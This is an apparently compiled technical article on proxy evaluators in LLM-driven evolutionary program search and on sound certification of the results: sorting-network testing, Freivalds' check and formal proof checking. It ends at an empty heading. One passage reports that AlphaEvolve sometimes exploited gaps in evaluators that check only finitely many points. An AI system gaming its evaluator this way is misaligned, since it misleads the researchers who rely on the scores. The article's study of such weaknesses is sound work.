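# Cheap approximate evaluators in evolutionary program search: ranking candidates with a proxy, certifying them with an independent check

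## How evolutionary search over programs works, and what its scores are for

Evolutionary program search finds computer programs by repeated variation and selection. It starts from one or a few simple programs, makes altered copies of them, runs the copies, scores what they produce, and draws the next round of copies mostly from those that scored well. The method descends from genetic programming, an older field whose systems altered code by rules that a person wrote in advance. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, point out that good rules of this kind are hard to design and differ from problem to problem. Newer systems use a large language model (LLM) to alter the code instead. Because the LLM was trained on a great deal of human code, its changes are more sensible than random ones.

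*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) uses a packing problem as a toy example. The task is to place N equal circles inside a unit square so that their common radius is as large as possible. A person writes two pieces of code. The first proposes the centres of the circles, and its initial version can be very crude. The second, the evaluation harness, stays fixed during a run. It rejects malformed output, measures the distance from each centre to the nearest side and the distance between the two closest centres, and returns the largest radius that fits as the score. An LLM then writes a modified version of a program from the population, the harness runs and scores it, and a selection rule picks the next program to modify. Bérczi's research runs, which used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on harder problems, typically lasted 15 to 24 hours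 and produced more than 5,000 candidates.

A *candidate* is either a program that the search proposes or the object that such a program constructs. The distinction matters because people do not always want the program itself. They can use a rule for assigning jobs to machines directly, but in the packing problem they want the packing and no longer need the program once they have it. An *evaluator* is any procedure that takes a candidate and returns a score or a verdict.

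Evolutionary search can look for a mathematical object, such as a packing or a graph, by evolving programs that generate it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problem of finding a 50-vertex graph with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. Ordinary local search adds or removes one edge at a time, while program search changes the code that generates the graph. This can help because the best graph, like many good mathematical objects, has a short, elegant description, and many different programs can generate it. The countless mediocre graphs on which local search gets stuck may match no simple program. However, an LLM call takes far longer than changing an edge, so program search may try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

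### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, made the approach widely known. The user supplies a function called `evaluate` and a program skeleton, and the LLM rewrites only one short function inside the skeleton. One of its problems concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. The skeleton goes through all possible vectors in order of priority and adds each one that does not break this rule to the set. The LLM rewrites the priority function, which initially gives every vector the same value.

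FunSearch prompts the LLM with two earlier programs, sorted by score, and has it write a third. To keep the population from filling up with near-copies of one program, FunSearch divides it into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used about a million LLM samples, typically with 15 processes generating programs and 150 CPU evaluators scoring them. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, but it did so in only 4 of 140 runs.

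*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system that evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It needs thousands of LLM samples, where FunSearch used millions. Because it evaluates far fewer candidates, it can use far more compute on each, on the order of 100 compute-hours. Its best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method applied recursively.

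For mathematical objects, AlphaEvolve mostly runs in what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, which recovers much of the speed lost to slow LLM calls. Each evolving program is a search procedure that starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. One LLM call can thus start a fast search through millions of objects. The winning programs are often hard to interpret, and several of them may have contributed in succession to the final construction, but anyone can examine that construction without knowing how the search reached it.

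In *generalizer mode*, the goal is a single program that solves the problem at every size. The evaluator runs the program on a range of sizes and combines the results. In the finite-field Kakeya problem, for example, the aim is to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space built on arithmetic modulo a prime. AlphaEvolve's programs had to construct such a set for many large primes, and the score was the average normalized size. The program itself matters here because the hope is that its method works for infinitely many primes, beyond the finite number tested.

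ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, aims to cut the number of evaluations further. Before it runs a new program, it compares the code numerically with the programs already on the same island. If the match is too close, it asks another LLM whether the difference is meaningful. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report that the system took no more than 150 evaluations to beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square. They ran it for 75 generations to design procedures by which an LLM solves competition mathematics, and for 50 generations on programming contests. Such figures depend heavily on the task, and each system's developers choose the comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own open-source system did better than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on 6 of 9 problems under matched budgets.

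### The two jobs of a score

All of these systems use scores to decide which candidates get offspring or further testing. At the end of a run, people usually also use a score for a different purpose, to state what the winning candidate does.

Suppose a search should find a program that sorts every list of integers into ascending order. That requirement is the *specification*, the exact statement of what the candidate should do, including its assumptions. The evaluator runs each candidate on ten lists and counts how many come out sorted. This score is quite good for steering the search because it takes milliseconds to compute, and a program that sorts seven lists is probably a better parent than one that sorts two. Used this way, the ten-list test is a *proxy*, a fast evaluator that ranks or filters candidates but cannot by itself prove that they meet the specification.

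If each of the ten lists has at most eight entries, a candidate that sorts only the first eight entries of any list will score ten out of ten. Because it can fail on longer lists, it is a *false positive*, a wrong candidate that the evaluator accepts. A *false negative* is a correct candidate that the evaluator rejects. For example, a correct but slow sorting program may fail all ten lists if the test stops every run after a hundredth of a second.

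An evaluator is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate for which the claim is false. The ten-list test is not sound for the claim that the program sorts every list. A *referee* is the evaluator whose approval people accept as establishing the claim. Here, it might be software that checks a formal proof that the program sorts every list. Even a sound referee can produce false negatives, for instance when the program is correct but nobody has written the proof.

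Soundness depends on the claim as well as on the evaluator. The same ten-list test is perfectly sound for the modest claim that a program, if it behaves the same way on every run, sorts those ten lists. FunSearch's two main examples differ in just this respect. In the code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print, the cap-set evaluator checks that the finished set obeys the rule and returns its size. For 512 vectors that means about 131,000 pairs, each of which has exactly one possible third vector that would break the rule. A computer gets through them almost at once. If the checking code is right, a set of that size exists, and the search needs no separate proxy because the referee is fast enough to score every candidate. (Whether a larger set exists is another claim, on which this evaluator has no bearing.)

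The other example is online bin packing, in which a rule must put each arriving item into a bin without knowing what comes next. That evaluator also checks validity and counts exactly, but the researchers wanted to know how well a rule performs on new items. So they evolved the rule on generated instances and then tested it on standard benchmark sets. On the set with the fewest items, it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.81% for "best fit", a common rule. On the set with the most items, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. These results are good evidence of how the rule performs on similar instances, but they don't guarantee its performance on every possible stream of items.

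AlphaEvolve's engineering applications used separate checks to rank candidates and to test the final result. When it rewrote compiler-generated code for attention, the central computation of most LLMs, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Novikov and colleagues then had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. For scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, a simulator scored candidates on past workloads, and the winner was then tested on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The evolved function posed little risk to correctness because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job.

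A proxy can guide the search even if nearly all its scores are wrong, as long as it ranks the programs in roughly the right order. One of ShinkaEvolve's selection rules uses only that order. When choosing the next parent, it gives the program of rank r a weight of 1/r^α. At α = 0 all programs have equal chances, and as α grows the rule approaches always picking the top-ranked one. With three programs and α = 1, the chances are about 55%, 27% and 18%, whatever the scores. FunSearch's rule is more sensitive to errors in the scores, because a program's chance of selection rises exponentially with its score, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order.

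### Why the full evaluation cannot run on every candidate

For cap sets, the search can score every candidate with the independent check and needs no proxy, but this is impractical for most other claims. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so a machine that tested a billion orders per second would need about 77 years to confirm that one sorting program handles them all, and the result would not cover longer lists. A proof avoids the enumeration, but a person or program has to find one for each candidate. Experts also can't certify thousands of versions of a piece of compiler code, most of them worthless, and a company can't try each scheduling rule on its live machines.

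Even moderate evaluation times add up quickly. FunSearch needs each evaluation to take at most about 20 minutes on one CPU. A million 20-minute evaluations would keep its 150 evaluators busy for three months. At AlphaEvolve's 100 compute-hours per candidate, evaluating 5,000 candidates would take a single machine 57 years. Using a cheaper LLM can increase the number of evaluations. On one inequality that is easy to score, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and each call adds an evaluation.

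Adding machines speeds up evolutionary search only up to a point, because a child program needs a score before the search can sensibly choose it as a parent. AlphaEvolve reached its faster matrix multiplication through 15 mutations. If each had needed a ten-hour evaluation that couldn't be split across machines, a line of 15 would have taken more than six days, however many machines were available. AlphaEvolve can save time by giving candidates easy tests first and dropping the weak ones early.

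Besides being slow, the referee often returns only a yes or no, and when every early candidate fails, selection has no basis for preferring one to another. Bérczi had this problem in experiments on a conjecture about rearranging algebraic bases into a grid. Complete successes were rare, so Bérczi added a reward for each valid column. Finding such a score can take most of the human work. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a mathematical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an account of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover the constraints and rewards that steered it toward valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues probably had an easier start because many of their problems already had a quantity to maximize or minimize.

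### The older practice of approximate fitness

Engineers faced the problem of slow evaluation long before LLMs wrote code. In evolutionary computation, a candidate's score is called its "fitness". *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) reviewed an already large literature on replacing slow fitness functions with faster ones. The standard case was aerodynamic design, where a single three-dimensional simulation of airflow could take over ten hours on a high-performance computer. Other searches, such as those for music or art, relied on human judges, who got tired.

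An evaluator's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the full evaluation, and it can be traded for speed in several steps. *Surrogate-assisted evolutionary computation* (Jin, 2011) gives the example of a turbine blade, for which the full evaluation is a wind tunnel test. A detailed simulation of the flow is faster, and one that ignores viscosity and heat conduction is faster still. Under some conditions, a two-dimensional simulation can replace a three-dimensional one. The fastest option is a formula or neural network, fitted to past results, that predicts performance directly from the blade's shape. Jin calls efficient models that approximate a fitness function surrogates, or meta-models. Some methods use no model and instead estimate a child's fitness from that of its parents.

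According to the 2005 survey, a surrogate fitted to limited data is almost never accurate everywhere, and a search that relies on it alone is very likely to converge on what Jin calls a false optimum, a design that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the original function. The usual remedy was to evaluate some of the candidates, or all of them in some generations, with the original function. This works well enough for engineering design, because a blade that performs slightly worse than predicted is still usable. Program search can also converge on false optima, but its requirement is stricter, since a program that fails to sort even one list in a million does not meet its specification.

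## Why passing a fast, unsound test does not certify a program

A sorting network is a very simple program, so it is a good case for working out how much a passed test proves. It has a fixed number of wires, each carrying one number, and a fixed list of comparators. Each comparator joins two wires and swaps their numbers if the larger is on the upper wire. The network is correct if the numbers come out in ascending order from top to bottom, whatever order they started in.

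In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations, looking for 16-wire networks with as few comparators as possible. Each network's score was the percentage of inputs it sorted, which gives partial credit to networks that are nearly right and can be estimated from a random sample of inputs.

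### One failing input among 65,536

By the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every input made up only of 0s and 1s sorts every input. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) explains that this reduces the number of tests for n wires from n! to 2^n. For 16 wires, that means 65,536 tests instead of about 21 trillion, the number of orders in which 16 different numbers can arrive.

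To see why the principle holds, suppose a network outputs a 9 above a 4. We then run it again with every input number greater than 4 replaced by a 1 and every other number replaced by a 0. The order of any two numbers either stays the same or becomes a tie, so the 0s and 1s can follow the same paths as the numbers they replaced. A 1 therefore comes out above a 0, and the network fails on this binary input too.

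A computer can run the complete binary test of a 60-comparator network, about four million comparisons, in a fraction of a second. Testing every network in one of Hillis's populations this way would have taken 4.3 billion network runs per generation. Each extra wire doubles the number of test inputs. Parberry's *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* shows that the general verification problem is co-NP complete, so probably no method stays fast for all networks as they grow.

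The complete test can leave out only the 17 binary inputs that are already in order. According to Parberry, for each of the others there is a network that fails on that input and sorts all the rest. For example, a three-wire network with a comparator between the top and middle wires, followed by one between the middle and bottom wires, sorts seven of the eight binary inputs but turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1. Adding another comparator between the top and middle wires at the end would fix it.

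If a 16-wire network fails on only one of its 65,536 binary inputs, testing 300 different inputs chosen at random will miss the bad one with probability 1 − 300/65,536, or 99.5%. Even testing 32,768 inputs, half of the total, would miss it half of the time.

The 300 passes support an upper bound on how often the network fails, but they do not prove that it is correct. If the tester draws the inputs independently and the network fails on a fraction p of all inputs, the probability that all 300 tests pass is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% this is 4.9%, so the tests would very probably have exposed a network that fails that often. Zero failures in 300 draws therefore bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the bound at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of draws.

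This bound allows up to 655 failing inputs, which is 1% of 65,536. Lowering it to one input in 65,536 would take about 196,000 draws, three times as many as the complete test requires. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) recommends reporting a result together with the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. Here, that means reporting that the network probably fails on less than 1% of random binary inputs, and that nobody has shown that it sorts every input. Even the weaker claim is justified only if the tester chose the network before drawing the inputs, because picking the best scorer out of many favours networks whose failing inputs happened not to be drawn.

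The failure rate also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Suppose the tester uses random orderings of 16 different numbers instead of random 0s and 1s, and the network fails on only one binary input. If that input contains eight 1s, the network fails on an ordering only when the eight largest numbers are in the same positions as those 1s. There are 12,870 equally likely ways to place them, so 300 random orderings catch the fault only about 2% of the time. If the bad input contains a single 1, the network fails on one ordering in 16, and 300 orderings are almost certain to catch the fault.

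Most programs have no zero-one principle, so testers have no short list of inputs that would prove a program correct. In *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), an LLM coding agent wrote rules for managing a cache, a small fast memory that has to drop old items to make room for new ones. In ten independent runs, the agent produced one rule with a double-free bug, meaning that the code released the same piece of memory twice. Bugs of this kind can crash a program or corrupt its data, but the tests never triggered this one.

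### Why most survivors can be wrong

The probability that a program is correct, given that it passed the test, depends on both the test and how many correct programs the search produced.

Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidates, of which 10 are valid. The proxy accepts all 10 and 0.5% of the 99,990 invalid ones, or about 500. So about 510 candidates pass, and only 2% of them are valid.

This proxy is an excellent filter because it keeps every valid candidate while reducing the number to check from 100,000 to 510. If the independent check takes an hour per candidate, the total checking time falls from more than 11 years to about three weeks. But the proxy is nearly useless for certifying programs, since 98% of the survivors are invalid.

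If 10 of 100,000 candidates are valid, the odds that a given candidate is valid are 1 to 9,999 before the test. A valid candidate is 200 times as likely to pass as an invalid one (100% against 0.5%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 200, to about 1 to 50. If 1,000 candidates were valid instead, about 67% of those that passed would be valid. If none were valid, about 500 would still pass, compared with about 510 when 10 are valid. The number of survivors therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the pool contains a few valid candidates or none.

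For 99% of the survivors to be valid in the original example, the proxy could accept only about one in a million invalid candidates. Running a deterministic proxy twice doesn't help, because the same 500 invalid survivors pass again. A second proxy with the same error rate would leave only two or three of them if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but proxies for the same task tend to have the same gaps. For example, two tests that use only lists of up to eight entries will both accept a program that sorts just the first eight.

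### A fast check with a bound on its error

A check can avoid this problem if it draws new random numbers each time and has a known probability of exposing any wrong candidate. The classic example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 check for matrix products, which tests whether a matrix C equals the product AB without computing AB.

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, describe one round of Freivalds' algorithm, which checks whether AB = C. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to make a random vector r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that product with C times r. If the two vectors differ, C is wrong. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the usual way of computing AB takes a billion multiplications, while one round takes about three million.

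If C is wrong, it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the difference AB − C, which has at least one nonzero entry d. C passes only if D times r is zero in every row. In the row that contains d, suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the one for d's column. The other entries contribute some number s to the total, and the last coin makes the total either s or s + d, with equal probability. These two numbers differ, so at least one of them is nonzero, and C fails if that one comes up.

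Ji and colleagues give a small example of an error that a fixed test always misses. The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps the columns to give (6, 5) and (6, 7). An older error-detection method compares row and column sums, which the swap leaves unchanged, so repeating the method never catches the error. Comparing row sums amounts to running Freivalds' check with r always set to (1, 1). If a fair coin flip instead sets each entry of r to 0 or 1, two of the four possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), expose the swap, so each new round has a one-half chance of catching it.

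After k independent rounds, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2^k. Forty rounds bring this below one in a trillion. Suppose a search produces a million candidate programs for multiplying matrices, and the evaluator runs each one on a new pair of matrices and checks the output with 40 rounds. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any wrong output passes is at most 1,000,000/2^40, or about 0.9 in a million. A proxy that wrongly accepts 0.5% of invalid candidates would let through about 5,000 in a million.

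Forty rounds on matrices of this size take about an eighth as much work as direct multiplication. Wrong outputs take much less work to reject, because the checker can stop at the first failed round, which on average comes within two rounds. However, the check covers only the products it examines, so a program that multiplied one pair of matrices correctly may still fail on another.

The bound requires the checker to draw its random vector after the candidate's output is fixed. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes this order, in which one party states the product and the other then picks the vector. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) points out that the check always accepts a wrong product if the vector is zero at every column containing an error. If an evaluator used the same vector throughout a search, programs whose errors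 fell only in those columns would score well and produce offspring. Keeping the vector secret would not be enough, because the scores carry information about it. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar weakness in Slalom, an earlier system that reuses a secret vector, which gradually leaks as the system answers queries. If the checker draws a new vector for every candidate, the union bound holds even though the search uses earlier results to breed later candidates.

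Merbaum and colleagues also show how a small change can make an unsound check sound. Their system lets a laptop check that a remote server has run an LLM correctly, mostly by checking matrix-vector products. If the laptop examined only t of a product's m entries, it would miss a single wrong entry with probability at least 1 − t/m, the same formula as for the sorting network with one bad input. They therefore use an error-correcting code, which mixes the entries so that an error in even one changes a large share of the encoded entries. If an error changed at least a tenth of them, for example, a check of 300 random encoded entries would miss it with probability at most 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. In the sorting network, 300 tests missed the fault 99.5% of the time.

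In trials on a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the laptop took 7.27 milliseconds to do its part of the work, including steps to keep its input private, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to do the multiplication itself. Preparing the encoded matrix takes longer, but this is needed only once per matrix, and anyone can verify the result.

A test's speed does not determine whether it is sound. Running a sorting network on 62,000 of its 65,536 binary inputs takes nearly as long as the complete test, yet it would still miss a network's only failing input about 5% of the time. A fast check can also be sound. Dwivedula and colleagues made double-free bugs impossible by having the LLM write in a restricted language without pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unbounded loops. Checking that a program follows the rules of such a language takes little time and proves that the program has no memory errors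 and eventually stops. It does not prove that the program manages the cache well, which still has to be measured.

### Evidence that works in only one direction

Freivalds' check has *one-sided error*. It can accept a wrong product, but in exact arithmetic it never rejects a right one, so a single failed round proves the product is wrong. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the checker must allow a small difference. Ji and colleagues show that a very small error can then go undetected, while large ones remain easy to catch. Testing a sorting network also has one-sided error, because one unsorted output proves the network is wrong, but a network that sorts 300 test inputs correctly may still fail on others.

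A record also proves a bound in only one direction. FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions gives a lower bound, since the largest cap set must have at least that many. In a minimization problem, a valid example gives an upper bound, so a correct 60-comparator sorting network proves that 60 comparators are enough for 16 wires. Failing to find a larger cap set or a smaller network does not prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

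The history of 16-wire networks shows how misleading such failures can be. As Hillis recounts, Bose and Nelson found a method in 1962 that needed 65 comparators and conjectured that this was the best possible. Two years later, others found a network with 63, and many people again thought it couldn't be improved. In 1969 Shapiro found one with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60. Hillis's own search stopped at 65 until he let the test inputs evolve along with the networks, and then it reached 61. It would have been wrong to conclude from these runs that 61 was the minimum, because Green's network had been published years earlier.

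Nobody has since beaten Green's 60 or proved it optimal. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists the proven lower bound as 57, so the minimum could be anywhere from 57 to 60.

Proving that no smaller network exists requires an argument that covers every possible network, so an evolutionary search that fails to find one is not a proof. For 11 and 12 wires, the best known networks had 35 and 39 comparators, and Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, proved that these numbers are minimal. He ruled out every 11-wire network with fewer than 35 comparators, using a computer search that discarded large groups of networks at once, with a mathematical reason for each. The result for 12 wires then followed from an older theorem, which implies that adding the twelfth wire requires at least four more comparators.

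### When the referee can also be wrong

An independent check can also be wrong. The program that tests all 65,536 inputs may have a bug, or a hardware fault may corrupt its result. Ji and colleagues cite a supercomputer with 131,072 processors in which a fault corrupted cached data every four to six hours. The one-in-a-million bound for Freivalds' check covers only errors from unlucky random choices, and the risk of a bug in the checking code is surely higher than that. An independent check may therefore seem to differ from a proxy only in being more reliable.

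But a proxy accepts wrong candidates even when everything works as intended. A flawless implementation of the 300-input test still passes the faulty sorting network 99.5% of the time. The complete test accepts a wrong network only if something it relies on is faulty, such as the code, the machine or the proof of the zero-one principle. A check's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for its result to be reliable. The complete test has a small trusted base, and its code is a short loop that another programmer can rewrite from scratch and run on a different computer. The trusted base does not include the search that found the network, which may involve thousands of lines of code and an LLM that nobody fully understands.

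The claim must also be exact enough to make clear what would refute it, such as "this network sorts every input of 16 numbers" rather than "this network sorts well." If the check is randomized, its error bound must hold for every wrong candidate. The 0.5% in the base-rate example was an average over one pool of candidates, and some wrong candidates in that pool passed every time. Freivalds' check has an error bound of 1/2 per round for every wrong product, including one designed to pass.

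Keeping the trusted base small is more difficult when the claim is that something does not exist. Harder's search was complicated and ran on many processors at once, so a bug could easily have made it skip a case. He therefore had the search record its derivation in a certificate that a separate program could check step by step. He also proved that program correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs). *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) describes a similar approach in an earlier project, which showed that no nine-wire sorting network has only 24 comparators. The researchers proved their method sound in Coq, another proof assistant, so that they could generate a correct checker from the proof.

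Even then, the reader has to trust that the proof assistant works and that the formal definition of a sorting network matches what people mean by one. Harder's definition takes a few lines, so a reader who cannot follow the search can still check that the definition describes the right problem.

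## Choosing a proxy and measuring how well it ranks

A proxy is faster than the full evaluation because it omits some parts or replaces them with estimates. Which parts it omits or estimates determines which candidates it scores inaccurately.

### Fewer tests, shorter runs and coarser simulations

The simplest proxy runs only some of the tests in the independent check. It misses faults that appear only in the tests it leaves out. It also ranks badly if its tests are too easy or too hard, because a test that every candidate passes, or every candidate fails, doesn't help rank them. If nine of ten tests are like this, the score only separates candidates that pass the remaining test from those that fail it.

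Some conditions cover infinitely many cases. For example, a program can test whether a function ever drops below zero by evaluating it at a finite set of points, but it may miss negative values between them. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such gaps.

Another option is to stop the evaluation early, which favours candidates that start well over those that finish well. Testing a fast-charging schedule on a physical battery takes about four days for 100 charging cycles. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates 30 cycles at each of three temperatures and predicts the battery's lifespan from its early loss of capacity. A schedule whose damage appears only later could score too high.

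A simulation can also run on a coarser grid. In one task, designing a chip layout that sends two wavelengths of light to different outputs, Liu and colleagues found that the error of a coarse simulation depended on the layout's shape. For ranking, this variation matters more than the size of the error, because overrating every layout by ten points leaves their order unchanged. But if the simulation overrates one layout by ten points and another by two, it may rank the worse one first.

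### Partial credit and continuous scores

Bérczi's reward for each valid column was a form of *partial credit*, which gives the search a direction before any candidate passes. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, also recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. If the evaluator returned no score for such a program, AlphaEvolve would ignore it, even though one small change might make it correct. For hard constraints, the guide similarly recommends a penalty that shrinks as a candidate gets closer to satisfying them.

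If the penalty for breaking a rule is too small, a candidate that breaks it can outscore one that obeys it. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in a problem of Paul Erdős, which asks for the largest set of integers between 1 and N such that ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for all a and b in the set. They divided the size of the set by N and subtracted 1 for each pair that broke the rule. Since the size divided by N is never more than 1, only a valid set could have a positive score.

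A graded score can work where a count of successes does not. One example is the problem of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. A solution needs 21 touching pairs, but counting those pairs gives a search little guidance. Two cylinders touch only when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so a random arrangement scores zero, and so does almost every small change to it. The count stays the same even when the gap between two cylinders shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001.

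Georgiev and colleagues instead calculated how far the distance between each pair of axes was from 2, squared these differences, and added them up. AlphaEvolve had to minimize this sum, the *loss*. Almost any small movement changes the loss, so the search can use it to check whether a step was in the right direction. In two hours, AlphaEvolve reduced the loss to about 10^−23, which means every distance was within a few trillionths of 2. Georgiev and colleagues credit the continuous loss with making the search faster and more successful.

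The loss is still only a proxy, because finding cylinders that nearly touch does not prove that an exact arrangement exists. Georgiev and colleagues considered their result close enough for known methods to turn it into a proof, and other mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders are possible. With eight cylinders, the loss never fell below 0.003, which is some evidence, but not proof, that seven is the maximum. All contacts had to lie within a cube with sides of length 100, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise have scored well through rounding errors.

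Partial credit can also lead the search towards a solution that does not exist. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve tried to place 17 points in the plane so that no six of them form a convex hexagon. Mathematicians had already proved that any 17 points, no three of them on a line, contain at least one such hexagon. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with exactly one, which is the best possible result even though it looks like a near miss.

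A fast evaluator doesn't guarantee progress either. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to search for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check a candidate very quickly, but AlphaEvolve did not find such a matrix. It could not even reproduce a publicly available one with 428 rows.

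Sometimes the most practical proxy is a related quantity that is easier to compute. Georgiev and colleagues looked for wave patterns with low peaks on a sphere. Finding the highest peak can be slow, so they minimized the average fourth power of the wave's height, which they could calculate exactly. The fourth power gives tall peaks extra weight, but a very narrow spike adds little to the average, so a pattern can score well and still have a high peak.

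Nagda and colleagues used a proxy that can underrate a graph but never overrate it. They wanted graphs from a certain family whose vertices can be split into two groups with as many edges as possible running between the groups. Checking whether a graph belongs to the family is fast, but finding its best split takes exponential time. They therefore made each candidate a graph together with one split, and scored it by the share of edges that crossed the split. The graph's best split has at least as large a share, so the score is a lower bound on the graph's true value, though it can be far too low if the split is poor. With this method and a similar one for a related problem, they found graphs with up to 163 vertices, whereas earlier work had stopped at 12.

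### Scores from a fitted model or a language model

Surrogates, the fitted models that Jin surveyed, become unreliable when the search moves away from the candidates they were fitted to. Liu and colleagues fitted a model to variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and used the model's predictions to guide a wider search. As the search moved away from the natural protein, predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

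Programs are particularly difficult for proxy models to score. One common approach converts each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and assumes that programs with similar embeddings perform similarly. But changing a single character can break a program, and two very different programs can do the same thing. Liu and colleagues tested such a proxy on five design tasks, and in four of them the search did worse with the proxy than without one.

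An LLM can also act as the judge. In another of their comparisons, an LLM predicted the quality of a new program from up to 50 earlier programs and their results. This approach made less progress than their own method on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens, the units of text that an LLM processes. The wording and length of the prompt can affect an LLM's judgments, which may sound confident even when it has misinterpreted the code. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to calculate scores with ordinary code rather than an LLM. An LLM judge makes more sense for qualities that code can't measure, such as the clarity of an explanation.

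### Testing a proxy on a sample

Before starting a long search, it is worth scoring a sample of candidates with both the proxy and the referee, or with the most accurate evaluation available if the referee gives only a pass or fail. One way to compare the two rankings is *Kendall's τ* (tau), a measure of rank correlation. It is the share of all candidate pairs that the proxy puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, −1 means the order is exactly reversed, and random ordering gives 0 on average. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

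A proxy can have a high τ and still rank the best candidates badly. Suppose it ranks 1,000 candidates perfectly except for the top 100, which it shuffles at random. Pairs within the top 100 are only 4,950 of the 499,500 total, and the proxy orders about half of them correctly by chance, so τ is 0.99. Yet the best candidate has only a 10% chance of appearing in the proxy's top ten.

Another important measure is therefore the share of the truly best candidates that the proxy keeps. If the proxy's top 100 out of 1,000 candidates include eight of the ten that the referee scores highest, sending only those 100 to the referee keeps 80% of the best candidates and cuts the referee's work by 90%. A related measure, *regret*, is the gap in quality between the best candidate overall and the best one in the proxy's top few. A third, *NDCG*, compares the top of the proxy's ranking with the true ranking,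 giving most weight to the first places, and has a maximum of 1.

The sample has to include candidates that the proxy scores poorly, or it will miss good ones that the proxy would throw away. It also has to be large enough to distinguish a real correlation from chance. In a sample of 40, a proxy that ranks candidates at random will have a τ above 0.22 or below −0.22 about one time in 20.

The last thing to measure is how long each proxy call takes. A proxy that takes half as long as the referee saves little time, however well it ranks. The estimate should also include the resources used to build the proxy, which may involve many referee evaluations and LLM calls, averaged over all the candidates it will score.

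A proxy that does well on this test at the start of a search can do badly later without having changed at all. Suppose its score equals a candidate's true quality plus a random error that does not depend on the quality and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between score and quality is

σ / √(σ² + 0.5²).

Early in the search, good and bad candidates are mixed together. If σ is 1, the correlation is 0.89. After many rounds of selection, the survivors may all be about equally good. If σ has fallen to 0.1, the correlation is only 0.20. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the proxy orders about 85% of pairs correctly in the first case but only 56% in the second, which is not much better than chance.

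To bring the correlation back to 0.89, the error would have to shrink from 0.5 to 0.05. If the error comes from chance, such as a random choice of test cases, averaging 100 independent runs would achieve this, but would take 100 times as much computation. If it comes from something the proxy always leaves out, repeating the run does not help, and the search needs a different proxy. Either way, researchers have to keep comparing the proxy with the referee on recent candidates as the search goes on, because a test on the first generation is a poor guide to how the proxy will rank the last.

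### Combining weak proxies into a better one

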